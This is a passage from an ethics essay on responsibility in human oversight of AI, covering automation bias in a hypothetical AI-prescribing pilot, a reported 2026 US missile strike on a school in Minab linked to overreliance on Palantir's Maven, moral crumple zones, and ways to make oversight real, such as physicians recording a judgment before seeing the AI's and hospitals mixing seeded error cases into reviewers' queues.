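The physician's intentions could be a problem if she works for the company. Sterz and colleagues warn about role conflicts, and the pilot can advance only if physicians agree with the AI 95% of the time, so a physician who wants it to advance has a reason to agree. Even if she doesn't want that, automation bias may lead her to agree too often. The agreement rate then partly measures her inattention, and poor oversight may lead the pilot to reduce oversight sooner. If physicians wrote down their own choice before seeing the AI's, a high rate would be much better evidence that the AI was ready.

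In the second stage, the physician has less causal power because she reviews the decision too late to prevent the first dose. She may have less time pressure and may know how the patient's skin reacted. But the AI's success in the first stage gives her a reason to relax.

Once physicians check only a sample of the AI's prescriptions, they have no causal power over most prescriptions and know about those only if a patient reports a problem. The people who set the AI's limits and the sample size then come closest to meeting the conditions for responsibility, but only for risks they could have foreseen.

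### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) calls the attack the deadliest reported strike of the war.

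Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from officials speaking to reporters. Torpey summarises a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. They said some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. They also described a series of preventable failures, including relying too heavily on AI technology from Palantir, a US software company. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Newsweek reports that officials also blamed outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. It adds that Palantir's Maven system helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

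Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. By November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) was describing the company's focus on protecting civilians, but this sales pitch is not evidence about Minab.

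There is no published official finding on what the software displayed, who approved the target, or whether that person could have known it was a school. The military opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold them until after the November elections. Newsweek found that the Pentagon still hadn't released them by November 26.

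The officials and Palantir may both be right. Software can work as its makers intended while people rely on it for something it can't do, such as detecting that its data are out of date. Amodei's statement that a human makes the final decision also leaves open how much control that human has. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average, but many people may have worked on them at once, and some may have studied their targets for days. The average is a reason to ask how long the reviewers had, but it doesn't show how long that was.

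Different people could be responsible for each of the reported failures. If the intelligence was outdated, the people assigned to update it may be responsible. If someone ignored a warning, it matters who received it and whether they had the power to stop the strike. If officers relied too heavily on the AI, their responsibility depends on whether they had the time and information to check its output, and some of it may belong to the commanders who set the pace. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders can't fairly decide between these possibilities. The families also have no official explanation, and the immediate obstacle to getting one is secrecy, not the difficulty of understanding an AI.

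### The moral crumple zone

When investigators look for the person who made the final decision, they may find someone who had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish named this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

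One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators thought it had closed because a light on their panel had gone out, but the light showed only which signal the system had sent to the valve, not the valve's position. Many accounts blamed the operators' mistakes, though the panel had misled them.

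The death of Elaine Herzberg is a harder case. The Uber test car that hit her had a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Federal accident investigators found that her inattention was the probable cause, but they criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. Uber had earlier reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

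Vasquez had more control than the operators in Elish's clearest cases, because she could have put her phone away. But Uber could predict that some drivers would stop paying attention after hours in a car that rarely needed them. Doing something wrong doesn't make her responsible for everything that went wrong, and blaming her alone would leave the next driver with the same dull job.

Believers in basic desert should object to a moral crumple zone because it puts undeserved blame on the operator. Sceptics can object to it, as they do to other scapegoating, because punishing her does nothing to prevent the next accident.

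### Changing the job or moving the accountability

One response is to give overseers more control. Sterz and colleagues suggest training them on examples of the system's errors and having them judge a case before they see its output. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on workshops and psychological research into what makes jobs satisfying. It recommends giving overseers stimulating work that they can see is useful, with some autonomy and the chance to master the task. This may keep them attentive, though designers can't ensure that every overseer wants to do the job well.

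An employer can also test whether oversight works. At airports, software adds fake weapons to some X-ray images to see whether screeners notice them. A hospital could mix invented cases with known errors into a physician's queue, as long as it made sure that no real patient received the wrong treatment. The hospital could then estimate how many errors she catches, and seeing errors more often may help her find the real ones.

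But an employer might be tempted to increase operators' feeling of control without giving them more control. Pagliari and colleagues note that an illusion of control can keep operators engaged, although they acknowledge the ethical problem. The illusion would be especially unfair in a moral crumple zone, because an operator who felt in control would be more likely to accept blame for something she couldn't have prevented.

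Another response is to hold the organisations that design and use the system accountable. They decide how many cases a reviewer gets, what she can see and whether to use the system at all, and they have time to think about these decisions. Sterz and colleagues report that critics of human oversight want institutions to produce evidence that people can supervise a system before relying on their supervision. This requirement fits Gogoshin's demand for control before a system goes into use, and makes one part of that demand easier to check.

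Moving all of the accountability to the company would go too far, because its managers don't see the patient's form. A physician who has time to read it can prevent harm that they can't. People also seem to be more careful when they expect to have to justify their decisions. In a 2000 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people held accountable for their accuracy made fewer errors from automation bias. Sterz and colleagues caution that accountability can also cause stress.

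It seems best to hold the physician accountable for what she could do with the time and information she had, and the company for giving her so little of either. The company would then have a reason to improve her working conditions, since it could no longer use her signature as a defence. If she approved a harmful cream after a minute with a clear allergy warning in front of her, it would be fair to ask her why. If she had five seconds and the warning was on another page, the patient should instead ask whoever designed the screen and set the quota.
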